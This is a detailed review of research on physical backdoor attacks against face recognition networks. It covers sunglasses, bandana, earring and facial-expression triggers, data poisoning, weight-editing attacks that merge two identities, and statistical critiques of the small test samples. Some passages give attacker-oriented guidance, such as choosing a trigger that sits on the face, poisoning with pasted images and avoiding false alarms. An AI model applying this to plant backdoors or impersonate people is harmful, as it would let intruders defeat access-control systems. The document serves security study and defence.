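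The dependence on the network makes it harder for an attacker to choose who should wear the glasses. He could train his own network, test the glasses on several accomplices and send the one for whom they work best, but he does not know which network the victim uses, and a different accomplice might do better against it.

Picture quality also complicates comparisons between people in ordinary face recognition. Some people are more easily mistaken for others, and researchers have tried to measure this from impostor scores, the similarity scores a system gives to images of two different people. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) reports that these scores also change with pose, blur and noise, so a measure of facial distinctiveness based on them partly reflects the quality of the pictures.

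### How much five photographs can show

With five photographs per wearer, each success rate must be a multiple of 20%. Persons 1, 4 and 5 stayed below 100% in sunglasses, which takes only one failed photograph each.

A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with a result. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method keeps every true rate *p* under which a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would have a probability of at least 2.5%. If all five photographs succeed, the lower limit is the solution of

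*p*⁵ = 0.025

which is *p* ≈ 0.48. Someone for whom the glasses work only half the time would still get five out of five in about 3% of such tests.

| Successes out of 5 | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% to 72% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

All the intervals overlap, even those for observed rates of 0% and 100%, which share the range from 48% to 52%. The textbook formula, which takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, would be misleading here. For five successes out of five, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 100%. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, warn about this problem in face recognition, where error rates are often close to zero.

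Overlapping intervals don't determine whether two wearers differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. If one wearer succeeds in all five photographs and another in two of five, they have three failures in ten photographs. If the wearers were equally good, all 120 ways of placing those failures among the ten photographs would be equally likely. All three failures belong to the second wearer in 10 of these combinations and to the first in another 10, so the probability of a split this lopsided is 20/120, or about 0.17. By this test, called Fisher's exact test, the difference between 100% and 40% is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. With ten photographs each and the same two rates, the probability would be about 0.01.

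The calculation is also generous, because it assumes that someone picked the two wearers in advance. Five wearers form ten pairs, and a reader will naturally pick out the most different pair. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the standard of 0.05 by the number of pairs, which gives 0.005. Even the most extreme result, five successes against none, has a Fisher probability of 0.008, so no pair of wearers could pass the corrected test with five photographs per person.

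The comparison between networks is no stronger when the photographs are treated as a sample. Both networks were tested on the same photographs of Person 4, so the right test uses only the photographs whose outcome changed. If two changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, the two-sided p-value is 0.5. So although those photographs came out differently, we can't infer that Person 4 would generally do better on VGG-Face.

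All of this treats the photographs as independent, which they are not. A friend who sat for five pictures in one session probably had the same lighting, the same hair and the glasses resting on the same spot, so if one picture works, the next is more likely to work too. Five pictures from one session are therefore weaker evidence of how that person would do on another day than five pictures from five different days.

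The problem is worse for averages over several people. When every person has the same number of images, Fogliato and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated false non-match rate is

Var(*Y*) / *G*

where *Y* is the error rate measured for one person and *G* is the number of people. More photographs per person make each *Y* a little steadier, but they do nothing about real differences between people. Only testing more people does. The formula concerns pairs of images, but the same reasoning applies to the success rate of a backdoor.

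If the five wearers had 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 successes (invented numbers), the average would be 14 out of 25, or 56%. The margin of error would be about 19 points if the 25 photographs were treated as independent, but about 41 points if the five people were treated as the units. With the larger margin, the average for people in general could be anywhere from 15% to 97%. Even that range is optimistic, because the five were friends of the researchers and not a random sample.

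Fogliato and colleagues used simulated data to show that such intervals can easily lead to wrong conclusions. They gave two matching systems the same accuracy and tested them on 50 people with five images each. Three of the six methods they tried, including one that ignored the dependence between images, made one system look worse than the other. The Berkeley test also used five images per person, but only five people.

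Five friends are also too few to establish Chen and colleagues' claim about the reading glasses that "for any person, there exists at least one angle" that works. The claim held for all five, but that result is again compatible with a true share of 48%, so the glasses might not work from any of the five angles for about half of all people.

### Why the wearers might differ

Some of the differences between the five friends may well be real, and angle and lighting are the most obvious of several plausible reasons. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) used black-framed glasses as the trigger on a network with 100 people. The attack succeeded in 96% of photographs on average in simple conditions, but in only 9% in what they describe as complex conditions, where things like angle, distance and lighting changed. Conditions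 alone can therefore produce differences as large as any between the friends.

This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that even extreme side views could work, probably because their 20 real training photographs also included side views. Xue and colleagues got a similar benefit by randomly rotating, scaling, brightening and otherwise altering the poisoned images during training, which raised the success rate in complex conditions to 79%. Their attacker alters the images in every round of training, so he needs more control than someone who can only add photographs to the training data, although an attacker could presumably prepare some altered copies in advance.

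Chen and colleagues give one rate per person, not a result for each angle, so readers can't check whether the same angles failed for everyone. If the friends turned their heads by different amounts, the effect of angle would look like a difference between wearers.

The frame also sits lower on some people's noses than on others', and it covers more of a narrow face than of a wide one. Pasquini and Böhme found that moving or partly covering their square trigger could sharply reduce the attack's success, and that shrinking it reduced success more than enlarging it did. The edited images in the Berkeley test showed the glasses at only one size. When 200 poisoned images were used, nine-tenths of them were edited, so adding more may have done little to raise the success rate for someone whose glasses sat elsewhere. That could be why the rate stayed below 100% for three of the wearers in sunglasses.

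Face shape could also matter if a wearer looks a lot like one of the 1,283 people, because the network then has a strong alternative to the target. The acceptance threshold may then exaggerate a small difference, since a probability of 0.87 for the target counts as a success and 0.83 as a failure. Chen and colleagues report no probabilities for the individual wearers, so readers can't tell near misses from complete failures.

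The training data also differed between wearers. Each wearer was tested on a separately trained network, and any two of these networks shared only 15 of their 20 real photographs. Each network's training set left out the wearer's own photographs, which are the ones most like that wearer. Someone whose face or fit of the glasses was unusual in the group got a network trained on no similar examples, while someone who resembled another friend got one trained on five. A low success rate might therefore mean only that a wearer was unlike the other four, and the same person might do well with a different set of friends.

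A few people in the training data can change how a glasses backdoor behaves. In *Supplementary Materials for “Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World”* (2021), Wenger and colleagues tested 15 other pairs of sunglasses on networks with a sunglasses backdoor, and only one pair ever set it off. Three of the ten people in their clean data wore eyeglasses. When the researchers removed those three and trained new networks, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time. The Berkeley training sets differed much less from one another and came from a far larger collection, so the effect there was probably smaller. But the network learns the trigger from the poisoned photographs, and a quarter of the real poisoned photographs changed from wearer to wearer.

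The leave-one-out design can't separate these causes. Each friend had their own face, fit, photo session and training set, and perhaps their own target, and none of these varied independently. A better experiment would test many new wearers who hadn't contributed poisoned images, using the same network for all of them and photographing each on several days. Training that network several times would show how much of the variation in results is due to chance in training. Measuring where the frame sits in each picture would help distinguish fit from face shape.

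Pasquini and Böhme's experiment came closer to this with a different trigger. Eight volunteers held a printed square beside their faces in front of a webcam, and the researchers pasted the same square at the same position into a clean photograph of each volunteer. The backdoored network and the target were the same for all eight. The printed and pasted squares had similar success rates, but the network was usually less confident with the printed one, and the drop in confidence varied noticeably between people. For one volunteer, confidence was lower with the printed square even in its normal position, while for another it was lower only when the square was moved or altered. The target and the training set can't explain that difference, but the volunteers' different locations and lighting might.

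## The 2021 Chicago experiment with seven objects and ten volunteers

In the first large test of worn triggers, Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, four men and six women. The Berkeley test had used 50 photographs of five friends. The Chicago volunteers wore seven objects that anyone can buy: sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, a piece of white tape, clip-on earrings and two temporary face tattoos, one outlined and one filled in.

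The volunteers wear none of these objects in 535 of the photographs and one object in each of the other 2,670. The researchers took the photographs with a phone camera, indoors and outdoors, against varied backgrounds. If the photographs with objects are evenly divided, there are about 38 of each volunteer wearing each object, compared with five of each person wearing each pair of glasses at Berkeley.

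### Three networks and ten names

Wenger and colleagues started from three networks already trained to recognise celebrities, with the standard designs VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet. They gave each network a new last layer with ten outputs, one per volunteer, and retrained only the last two layers. Because the training set was small, they also flipped the pictures, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height during training.

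The researchers used four-fifths of the clean photographs for training. They then added randomly chosen photographs of people wearing one of the objects, all labelled as the target, until they reached the desired poison share, and kept the rest for testing. A 25% share is about 143 poisoned images and 428 clean ones, which leaves roughly 240 test photographs per object. They trained each combination of network and object ten times, with a different volunteer as the target each time, and averaged the results. The table gives the average attack success rate at a 25% poison share, with accuracy on clean images in brackets.

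| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

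Real sunglasses worn by the volunteers worked about as well as a digital trigger. When Wenger and colleagues used a digital square, the success rates were 91% on VGG16, 98% on DenseNet and 100% on ResNet50.

According to the paper's summary, all the objects except the earrings exceeded 90%, and the effect on clean images was negligible. However, the white tape also fell short of that mark on DenseNet. The effect on clean images was negligible for the sunglasses, but the stickers and tattoos lowered accuracy on two of the three networks to between 90% and 93%, from 99% or 100% without a backdoor. A firm that tested its system before launch might well notice that it was misidentifying about one photograph in ten.

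These rates are also easier to reach than the Berkeley ones, because the target only had to rank first among ten people, rather than receive a probability above 0.85 among 1,283. The Chicago researchers also counted all the test photographs with the trigger, which seems to include photographs of the target, for whom the "successful" result is just the correct identification. This makes little difference to the sunglasses' rate, but if a tenth of the test photographs were of the target, the earrings' 58% on ResNet50 would be about 53% for the other nine people.

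The sunglasses had a 100% success rate on two networks, so the attack must have worked in practically every photograph of every volunteer, with almost no difference between wearers. On DenseNet the rate was 94%, and the failures could have been spread evenly or could all have come from one volunteer, for whom the attack would have failed in 60% of the photographs. Wenger and colleagues report how much the rate varies between targets but give no rates for individual wearers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the differences between the Berkeley friends were typical.

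The Chicago experiment removes one doubt about the Berkeley test, that the network might have learned to recognise the photo session instead of the glasses. In Chicago, the clean and poisoned photographs of the same ten people were taken with the same phone, so the network could not use differences between cameras to determine which photographs to label as the target.

The victim's ordinary training routine may also have helped the attack. Xue and colleagues' attacker needed control over the training to alter his poisoned images in every round. The Chicago training program already rotated and shifted all the pictures, a standard way to improve accuracy, so it made some of these alterations without the attacker's involvement.

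The backdoor worked at more than one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Wenger and colleagues tried five values, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and those that produced a low loss on the clean photographs also planted the backdoor. A developer who tunes the system for everyday accuracy will therefore tend to choose a learning rate that suits the attacker.

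### Why earrings fail

The earrings' success rate rose slowly as the share of poisoned images increased. On VGG16, it reached only 80% at a share of 40%, by which point accuracy on clean images had fallen to 75%.

Wenger and colleagues considered whether the earrings worked less well because of their size, appearance or position. Size seems unlikely, because the tattoos are about as small and worked well. Appearance also seems unlikely. In separate runs on several other networks, black, yellow and sparkly earrings had average success rates of 77%, 70% and 72%, compared with 93% for sunglasses.

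The remaining explanation is the earrings' position. The researchers made class activation maps, which are heat maps of the parts of a picture that contributed most to the network's answer. In a network trained with the earrings as the trigger, these parts were on the face, whether or not the person wore earrings. Other networks, with and without backdoors, gave similar maps. This makes sense for networks that had already learned to tell celebrities apart, because the eyes, nose and mouth are useful for that, while the space beside the neck mostly contains hair, collars and background. Retraining only the last two layers also leaves most of the features the network has learned to detect unchanged.

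Heat maps show where a network responds, but they don't show what would happen if the trigger were somewhere else. Wenger and colleagues tested the effect of position by using image-editing software to move the earring to different angles and distances from the centre of the face. They trained three networks for each position, each with a different target. The success rate fell as the earring moved outwards.

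The researchers then moved the earrings to the middle of the face, moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck, and trained new networks.

| Trigger | Network | Success, on the face | Success, off the face | Clean accuracy, off the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99% | 69% | 91% |
| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98% | 58% | 88% |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% | 86% | 63% |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% | 72% | 93% |
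| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% | 88% | 66% |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% | 100% | 82% |

The earrings alone are weak evidence that position matters, because moving them also changed how visible they were. Hair or a turned head can hide a real earring, but one added to the nose by software is always visible. The sunglasses are better evidence because they were in plain view on the neck too, and still lost about 20 points on VGG16 and 27 on ResNet50.

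DenseNet is the exception. Sunglasses on the neck succeeded every time, slightly more often than on the face, and moving the bandana off the face lowered its success rate by only three points. The paper concludes that triggers off the face perform poorly whatever the object, and reports that the other two networks gave similar results to VGG16. The DenseNet success rates in its supplement don't support that.

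The off-face triggers consistently lowered accuracy on clean images, to between 63% and 93%. Wenger and colleagues found that the network often labelled the misidentified people as the target. They suggest that when the network can't make much use of the trigger, it instead links the target's name to features of the faces in the poisoned photographs, and then detects those features in clean photographs too.

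A simple calculation shows why that happens. Suppose the network cannot see the earrings at all. For any one volunteer, it then has a set of nearly identical photographs, of which a share π carry the target's name and the rest carry the volunteer's own. If it gives the target a probability *q* and the volunteer 1 − *q*, the average loss is

−π log *q* − (1 − π) log(1 − *q*)

which is smallest at *q* = π. At a poison share of 25%, the network should therefore give the target a probability of about 25% and the volunteer 75%. The right name still comes first, but with much less room for error, so an unusual photograph may tip the balance. At 40% the margin is only 60 to 40. This is the case of an attacker who forgets the trigger altogether, and real earrings come partway towards it, because the network sees them a little.

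Some of the high success rates in the table are less impressive than they look, because the networks also made many errors on clean photographs. The DenseNet with the bandana on the neck misidentified 36% of them. If all those errors named the target, the network would give that name to almost half of all clean photographs, counting the target's own. The 95% success rate is still well above that, but the gap is much smaller than for a network that names the target only in the target's own clean photographs. Such errors can't explain the result for the sunglasses on the neck. Even if every error named the target, the network would have named the target in only about 28% of clean photographs, compared with 100% of those with the sunglasses.

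The lesson for an attacker is to choose a trigger that sits on the face. Glasses do, and they also cover the area around the eyes, which these networks rely on.

### Training on pasted sunglasses

Wenger and colleagues tested whether an attacker could skip the tedious work of persuading people to pose wearing the trigger objects. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto clean photographs. They trained networks with these edited images as the only poisoned data, at poison shares of up to 40%, then tested the networks on more edited images and on photographs of volunteers wearing the real objects.

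The success rates for worn and pasted triggers rose together to high levels. The researchers conclude that pasted images can replace real ones in the training data, which makes the attack much easier to carry out.

The Berkeley researchers had found that the attacker needed real photographs as well as edited ones. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Berkeley's main runs used glasses so faint that a person would hardly notice them, while the Chicago examples show the objects in full view. Berkeley's network was also trained to recognize 1,283 people, including the target but not the wearer.

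The Chicago attacker also had the advantage of using a picture of the same sunglasses that people would later wear. He pasted it onto clean photographs of the same volunteers, taken with the same phone as the test photographs. Someone using portraits from the internet would have different faces, cameras and lighting. Unlike the Berkeley paper, the experiment shows that real sunglasses can activate a backdoor planted with only edited pictures. How well this would work with portraits of strangers is still unknown.

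### Blur, compression and video

Because a camera at a door rarely takes a perfect picture, Wenger and colleagues degraded the test photographs in three ways, but not the training images. They blurred the test photographs to imitate an out-of-focus lens or a moving person, compressed them as JPEG files with increasing loss of quality, and added random noise.

The attack held up well under all three. With the sunglasses and the bandana, the success rate stayed high even when the damage was bad enough to lower the network's accuracy on ordinary faces. With some of the smaller objects, such as stickers, success and accuracy declined together. This is roughly what one would expect if the damage destroys fine detail first. A network needs some of that detail to tell ten faces apart, but a dark band across the eyes is still visible in a blurry picture.

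So a poor camera may harm a system's ordinary users more than it harms an intruder in sunglasses. The attack is still not reliable in all conditions. Unlike blur and noise, changes of angle and distance move the glasses in the picture, and these changes at first defeated most of Xue and colleagues' attempts.

Wenger and colleagues also tried the attack on video, with the bandana as the trigger, and it succeeded 95% of the time. This suggests that the backdoor doesn't depend on posed photographs. But the video showed the same volunteers, so it provides little evidence about new people, and they didn't test the sunglasses on video.

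### An attacker who supplies 10 of 75 people

The main experiment assumes a powerful attacker, who can photograph everyone in the training data wearing the trigger, or at least some people from every class. In the firm with 200 employees, he would have to persuade all 200 to put on his sunglasses.

Wenger and colleagues dropped that assumption in a second experiment. They combined their ten volunteers with 65 people from PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. The attacker controlled only the volunteers' photographs, a quarter of which showed the trigger. The target was a randomly chosen public figure, who had never worn the object for the researchers. For each object, they trained five VGG16 networks, each with a different target.

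| Trigger | Success with 10 of 10 people | Success with 10 of 75 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 97% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 85% |
| White tape | 98% | 68% |

The results for the sunglasses did not change, and they also stayed above 95% in runs with up to 500 people. This setup is closer to a realistic attack than the main experiment. The attacker needs ten cooperative people but no photograph of the target, who can be someone he has never met. It also avoids the problem with the target's own photographs, since no public figure wears the trigger in a test photograph.

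The stickers and the tape did noticeably worse. This could be because 75 names include more alternatives to the target, and a small object influences the result less than a large one. The source of the target's photographs also changed, so the number of names may not be the only cause. The stickers' rate varied a good deal between targets, and with only five targets per object, the 85% is a rough figure.

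PubFig may have made the attack somewhat easier. Wenger and colleagues describe its pictures as similar to their own, mostly well-lit faces looking straight at the camera.

### Wearers whom the network already knew

In both experiments, the people who wore the trigger in the test photographs were also in the training data, which included clean photographs of them labeled with their own names. Because the researchers chose the poisoned images at random from the same ten people, the training data also included photographs of them wearing the trigger, labeled with the target's name. At a poison share of 25% in the main experiment, that comes to about 14 poisoned photographs per volunteer.

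In the Berkeley study, the network's training data included no images of the wearer. This may be the most important difference between the two studies, and it has both advantages and disadvantages.

Pasquini and Böhme found that a network is somewhat harder to fool if it has been trained on the wearer's face under the correct name. But a network trained on photographs of that person in the same sunglasses, labeled with the target's name, is more likely to give that name again. It could learn ten separate combinations of face and sunglasses without learning to give the target's name to anyone who wears the sunglasses. Some of the test photographs may even have been taken within minutes of the training ones, with the same shirt and the same wall behind.

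The Chicago results therefore apply best to an insider who is enrolled in the system and has slipped some pictures of himself into the training data. They are much less informative about an accomplice who does not appear in that data. Wenger and colleagues report no test with an unseen wearer, although their photographs would have allowed one. They could have left each volunteer out of training in turn, as the Berkeley researchers did, and would have had about 38 test photographs per person and object instead of Berkeley's five.

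I still expect sunglasses to work on many strangers, because they worked in every photograph of two of the five Berkeley friends.

 Two people are too few to put a number on it, however, and the Chicago averages can't supply one.

### Other sunglasses that set off the backdoor by accident

People would quickly notice a backdoor triggered by any pair of sunglasses, because on the first sunny day the system would identify many of the staff as the director. The attacker therefore wants only one pair to trigger it.

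At Berkeley, glasses other than the trigger never set off the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues tested 26 accessories that resembled their triggers, including the 15 pairs of sunglasses mentioned earlier. At first, only one of those pairs set off the backdoor, but all 15 did after the researchers removed the three eyeglass wearers from the clean data.

The likely reason, also suggested for Berkeley, is that clean photographs of people in eyeglasses stop the network from linking glasses in general with the target. Without those photographs, the network can pick out the poisoned ones by detecting anything worn on the eyes, so it doesn't need to learn what the attacker's sunglasses look like.

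This doesn't quite explain how specific the backdoor became. Eyeglasses have clear lenses, so the rule "dark lenses" would still have fitted all the training data, and under that rule most of the 15 pairs would have triggered the backdoor. The network evidently learned a narrower rule. Removing three of the ten people also left fewer names and fewer clean photographs, which may have contributed to the change.

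Chance does not plausibly explain the difference between one success and 15, even with so few pairs. If the 15 pairs were a random sample of sunglasses, the exact method used for the Berkeley wearers would put the true share of successes at no more than 32% in the first case and at least 78% in the second.

The Berkeley result of 0% fits this explanation, because a collection of 1,283 people from YouTube videos very probably includes many who wear glasses. The firm with 200 employees would also have many glasses wearers, which would help keep the backdoor secret.

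Varied training photographs that show people in their everyday glasses improve accuracy, but they also help hide a glasses backdoor. If the firm asked everybody to take their glasses off for the photographs, the backdoor might respond to almost any pair, and someone would probably notice within days. Varied photographs are still worth collecting, but as a simple test the firm could have a few people try on assorted glasses before launch. This would catch a backdoor that responds to many kinds of glasses, though it would probably miss one that responds to very few.

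*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a more systematic search. Its top five guesses included the accessory that triggered the backdoor, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute force.

Objects similar to the bandana also set off its backdoor. An attacker can try to prevent such false alarms by adding training photographs of people wearing similar objects, labeled with their correct names. This helped only partly in Chicago, and it requires still more photographs in the victim's training data. Wenger and colleagues advise choosing an object unusual enough to avoid false alarms but common enough not to attract attention.

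### Facial expressions as triggers

Facial expressions can also trigger a backdoor, and they are harder for border officers to prevent than sunglasses, which a traveller can be asked to take off. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) tested expressions using photographs of ten celebrities. When poisoned images made up a third of those under the target's name (about 5% of the whole training set, calculated from the paper's figures), a natural smile succeeded in 70% of the tests, narrowed eyes in 70%, arched eyebrows in 40% and a slightly open mouth in 30%. With twice as many poisoned images, the smile's success rate rose to 90%, while that of narrowed eyes fell to 60%. Each rate is based on only ten test photographs, so one photograph changes it by ten points, and the 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. The study also didn't test live smiles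 at a working door camera. Its evidence for smiles is much more limited than the Chicago evidence for sunglasses.

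## Whether success depends on who is impersonated

Wenger and colleagues report how much the success rate varied across the ten targets in the Chicago experiment. This is the most direct evidence on whether some people are easier to impersonate than others, because the experiment used real objects on real faces. With sunglasses, the success rate hardly depended on the target. The other experiments that varied the target used pasted triggers or no trigger at all, and some of them found large differences.

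### Ten targets and real objects

The table gives the standard deviation of the attack success rate across targets, in percentage points. The last column is from the experiment in which the attacker supplied 10 of 75 people and the targets were five public figures.

| Trigger | VGG16, ten targets | DenseNet, ten targets | ResNet50, ten targets | VGG16, five public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
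| Bandana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tattoo, outline | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dot stickers | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| White tape | 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Earrings | 4 | 2 | 4 | not tested |

A standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. If *r*ₖ is the success rate for target *k*, *r̄* is the average and *n* is the number of targets, it is

√( Σₖ (*r*ₖ − *r̄*)² / *n* )

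With sunglasses on VGG16 and ResNet50, the average success rate was 100% with a standard deviation of 0, so the attack worked equally well for all ten targets. On DenseNet the average was 94% with a standard deviation of 4, which could mean, for example, that five targets were at 98% and five at 90%, or that nine were at about 95% and one at about 82%.

With a standard deviation of 4, the attack cannot have failed completely for any target. None of ten numbers can lie more than three standard deviations from their average, so no target's rate can have been much below 82%. The white tape on DenseNet averaged 81% with a standard deviation of 8, so the rate for one target could have been as low as about 57%.

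In a set of five numbers, none can be more than two standard deviations from the average. The dot stickers' average of 85% and standard deviation of 12 could therefore come from four public figures at 91% and one at 61%. Five targets are also a small sample. For public figures in general, the usual 95% interval for the average is about 70% to 100% with the stickers and about 58% to 78% with the tape, which averaged 68%.

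Chance differences between training runs, rather than the targets, could account for part of this variation. Wenger and colleagues trained a new network for each target, with a new random selection of poisoned photographs, and they don't report repeated runs with the same target. The choice of test photographs probably explains little of the variation, because with about 240 independent photographs it would give the tape's success rate on DenseNet a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A standard deviation of 12 is therefore weak evidence that the target greatly affected the success rate, though one near 0 is good evidence that it had little effect.

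The figures also don't show results for individual pairs. Ten volunteers form 90 pairs of a wearer and a different target, but the rate for each target is an average over all the wearers. In principle, that average could include one wearer who never passes as the target, except with the sunglasses on VGG16 and ResNet50, where the rate is 100%.

Rates this close to 100% may hide smaller differences between targets. A quarter of the training images were poisoned, which may be far more than was necessary for the sunglasses backdoor to work. Some targets might require more poisoned images than others, and this test couldn't detect that.

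Most of the variation is in the tape and the stickers, which were also among the less successful triggers. A simplified calculation suggests why. Without the trigger, the network gives the wearer's own name a higher score than the target's. Call the difference *g*. It will usually be larger if the two people look very different. If the trigger raises the target's score relative to the wearer's by τ, the attack succeeds when

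τ > *g*

Suppose *g* is 3, 5 and 8 for three possible targets. A trigger that adds 10 succeeds with all of them, so the choice of target makes no difference, but a trigger that adds 6 fails with the third. Effects in real networks don't add this simply, but on this account the target should matter mainly when the trigger is weak.

### 240 pairs with a pasted trigger

The largest test of individual pairs is in Unnervik (2024), *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis from the Swiss university EPFL. Unnervik chose 16 celebrities from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of almost 500,000 photographs of more than 10,000 people, and trained a separate network for every combination of an impostor, whose photographs carry the trigger, and a target. Each of the 16 people could impersonate any of the other 15, so there were 240 networks.

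The trigger was a black-and-white checkerboard pasted onto the cheek. Unnervik made the poisoned images by copying the impostor's training photographs, adding the checkerboard and labelling them as the target. Each backdoor was therefore meant for one impostor, whereas a glasses backdoor is meant to work for anyone wearing the glasses.

Unnervik counted an attack as successful only if four rates all reached 80%: the attack success rate, the accuracy on all clean images, the accuracy on clean images of the impostor, and the accuracy on clean images of the target. By that standard, 94 of the 240 attacks (39%) succeeded.

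The results differed widely between people. No attack succeeded with the actor Jonathan Tucker or the actress Preity Zinta as the target, while 11 out of 15 succeeded with each of three others. As an impostor, Tucker succeeded once in 15 attempts, and the two best impostors succeeded nine times.

Some of the variation between people is chance, because each person's rate is based on only 15 networks. If all 16 people were equally suitable, their rates would still have a standard deviation of about 13 points. In Unnervik's results, the standard deviation is about 16 points for impostors and 28 for targets. The target therefore seems to have mattered more than the impostor in this experiment, and chance does not easily explain the difference.

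The attack counted as a failure if the network could not recognise the target in ordinary photographs, even if the impersonation worked, so differences in success between targets don't show that some faces are easier to impersonate. Such failures are more likely for targets with few photographs. Unnervik set aside 30% of the images for testing, so a person with 20 photographs would have six test images, and two mistakes would be enough to miss the 80% mark.

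The attack succeeded most often for people with around 100 photographs and less often for those with many more or many fewer. The number of the impostor's photographs also determined the number of poisoned images, which therefore varied from pair to pair. Much of the variation in success may have come from the make-up of the photograph collection.

The checkerboard may also have been a fairly weak trigger. In a small test, Unnervik found that a picture of a black flower tattoo worked in all seven networks it was tried in, the checkerboard in three of five, a small square in one of five and a small eyebrow in none of three. Success might have varied much less across the 240 pairs if the trigger had been the flower.

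### Backdoors made by editing the weights

An attacker with access to a trained network can edit its weights to make it confuse two particular people, without poisoning any training data. Experiments with this attack show how much success can vary between pairs of faces, but they are only loosely relevant to glasses because the impostor's face alone activates the backdoor.

In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) edited a ResNet-50 network that compared photographs with stored embeddings of 500 people. For each pair of an impostor and a target, their program tried 300 to 400 random changes to the network's first layer, each altering 1% of that layer's weights. It kept the changes that made the system accept the impostor as the target most often, provided accuracy on everyone else stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the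 original.

In 38% of the 150 pairs tested, the edited system accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time, and in 15% of the pairs it did so at least 40% of the time. For a few pairs the rate was as high as 75%.

Success seems to depend strongly on the pair, but each result also comes from a random search. A second search for the same pair might have given quite a different rate, and Dumford and Scheirer don't report one. They expect that better search settings would produce a high success rate for any pair.

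In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) calculated the changes directly instead of searching for them. One of their attacks hides a person by making the system treat two photographs of that person as showing different people. When they tried it on ten celebrities separately, it succeeded between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. The attack therefore worked about equally well on all ten, but this doesn't show whether success depends on who is impersonated, because the attack involves no impersonation.

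Their other attack is closer to impersonation, because it makes the system treat two people as the same person. Suppose *u* and *v* are the average embeddings of the two people, both scaled to length 1, and let *d* = *u* − *v*. The attacker edits the last layer so that it removes from every embedding *e* the part that points along *d*:

*P*(*e*) = *e* − ((*e*·*d*) / (*d*·*d*)) *d*

For *u*, the fraction comes to ½, and for *v* it comes to −½. This gives

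*P*(*u*) = *P*(*v*) = (*u* + *v*) / 2

so the two averages land on exactly the same point, however different the two people look. Single photographs lie scattered around their average, which is why the attack can still fail. The attacker also stretches the embeddings in the direction of the merged average to bring the two people's photographs closer together.

Zehavi and colleagues tested four pairs of people chosen for looking very different, including Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson and Rihanna with Jeff Bezos. The attack succeeded between 98.14% and 98.47% of the time. Randomly chosen pairs in the same setting averaged 94.82%, so an obvious difference in looks did not make the attack harder. The system's distance limit mattered more. When the researchers set it using a test collection full of lookalikes, which requires a stricter limit, the average for random pairs fell to 77.48%.

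Zehavi and colleagues used a different network from Dumford and Scheirer, so the two studies are not a controlled comparison. Still, their results suggest that much of the variation in the earlier study came from the search rather than the faces.

### Small image changes without a backdoor

Resemblance between the attacker and the target matters more when there is no backdoor. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) made small changes to photographs to fool VGG-Face, without poisoning its training data. They measured each change as the root mean square difference in pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255, and found changes above about 2 easy to notice.

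With changes no larger than that, the actress Abbie Cornish could pass as 58% of the 2,622 people the network could recognize. The actor Aaron Yoo could pass as 17.7% of them, and the composer A. R. Rahman as 6.5%. Li and colleagues suggest the rates differ because the training data contained more white people than people of other races.

Success also depended on the target. In one test, the attackers were all young white men. With a size limit of 1.5, they could pass as about 26% of other young white men, compared with 10% for randomly chosen attackers and targets. With a limit of 2, they could pass as around 40% of young white women or older white men, but only 32% of young black men. Li and colleagues conclude that a difference in skin colour was the hardest to overcome, but they didn't test black attackers with white targets.

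In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022), three attackers altered their own faces to match computer-generated images. About 22% of their attempts to break in or impersonate someone succeeded. Here too, the success of impersonation depended on how similar the attacker and the victim were.

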